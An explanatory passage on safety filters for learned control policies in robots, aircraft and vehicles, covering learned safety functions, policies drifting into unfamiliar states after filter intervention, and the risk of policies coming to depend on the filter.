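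A learned safety function can cover more harms, but it lacks the proof that made the filter attractive. It can classify a dangerous situation as safe because nothing similar appeared in its training data. In follow-up work the same year, Junwon Seo and colleagues made the filter estimate its uncertainty and avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. This is sensible for a robot arm, which can usually stop, but in an aircraft or on a motorway every available action may lead to an unfamiliar situation.

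In passenger vehicles, designers could add a learned function on top of the hand-written limits. It could make the ride gentler if a passenger appeared ill, but could not raise the maximum g-force or shorten the stopping distance.

### After the filter steps in

A filter can also put a trained policy in situations that its training didn't cover. Suppose a policy for flying a fighter jet learned to win by turning at 8 g, and a filter then limits the jet to 4 g. The jet will turn more widely than it did in training and end up in unfamiliar positions. The policy's next commands may be poor, so the filter may have to intervene again.

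One remedy is to leave the filter on during training, which Hobbs and colleagues note also makes trial and error safer. But a policy that never experiences the consequences of dangerous commands is less likely to learn to avoid them. In 2022, Nathaniel Hamilton and colleagues, including Hobbs, compared several filters and training methods in simulation and found that policies sometimes became dependent on the filter.

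How often a policy relies on its safety filter matters because filters can fail. Suppose a filter fails to prevent harm once in every 1,000 interventions. With a policy that triggers it once in 1,000 hours, someone is hurt about once in a million hours. With a policy that has learned to rely on the filter and triggers it 100 times an hour, someone is hurt about once in 10 hours.

Designers can discourage this by giving the policy a small penalty each time the filter intervenes during training. Before release, they should also run the policy in simulation with the filter off, and set maximum rates for both interventions and harm.
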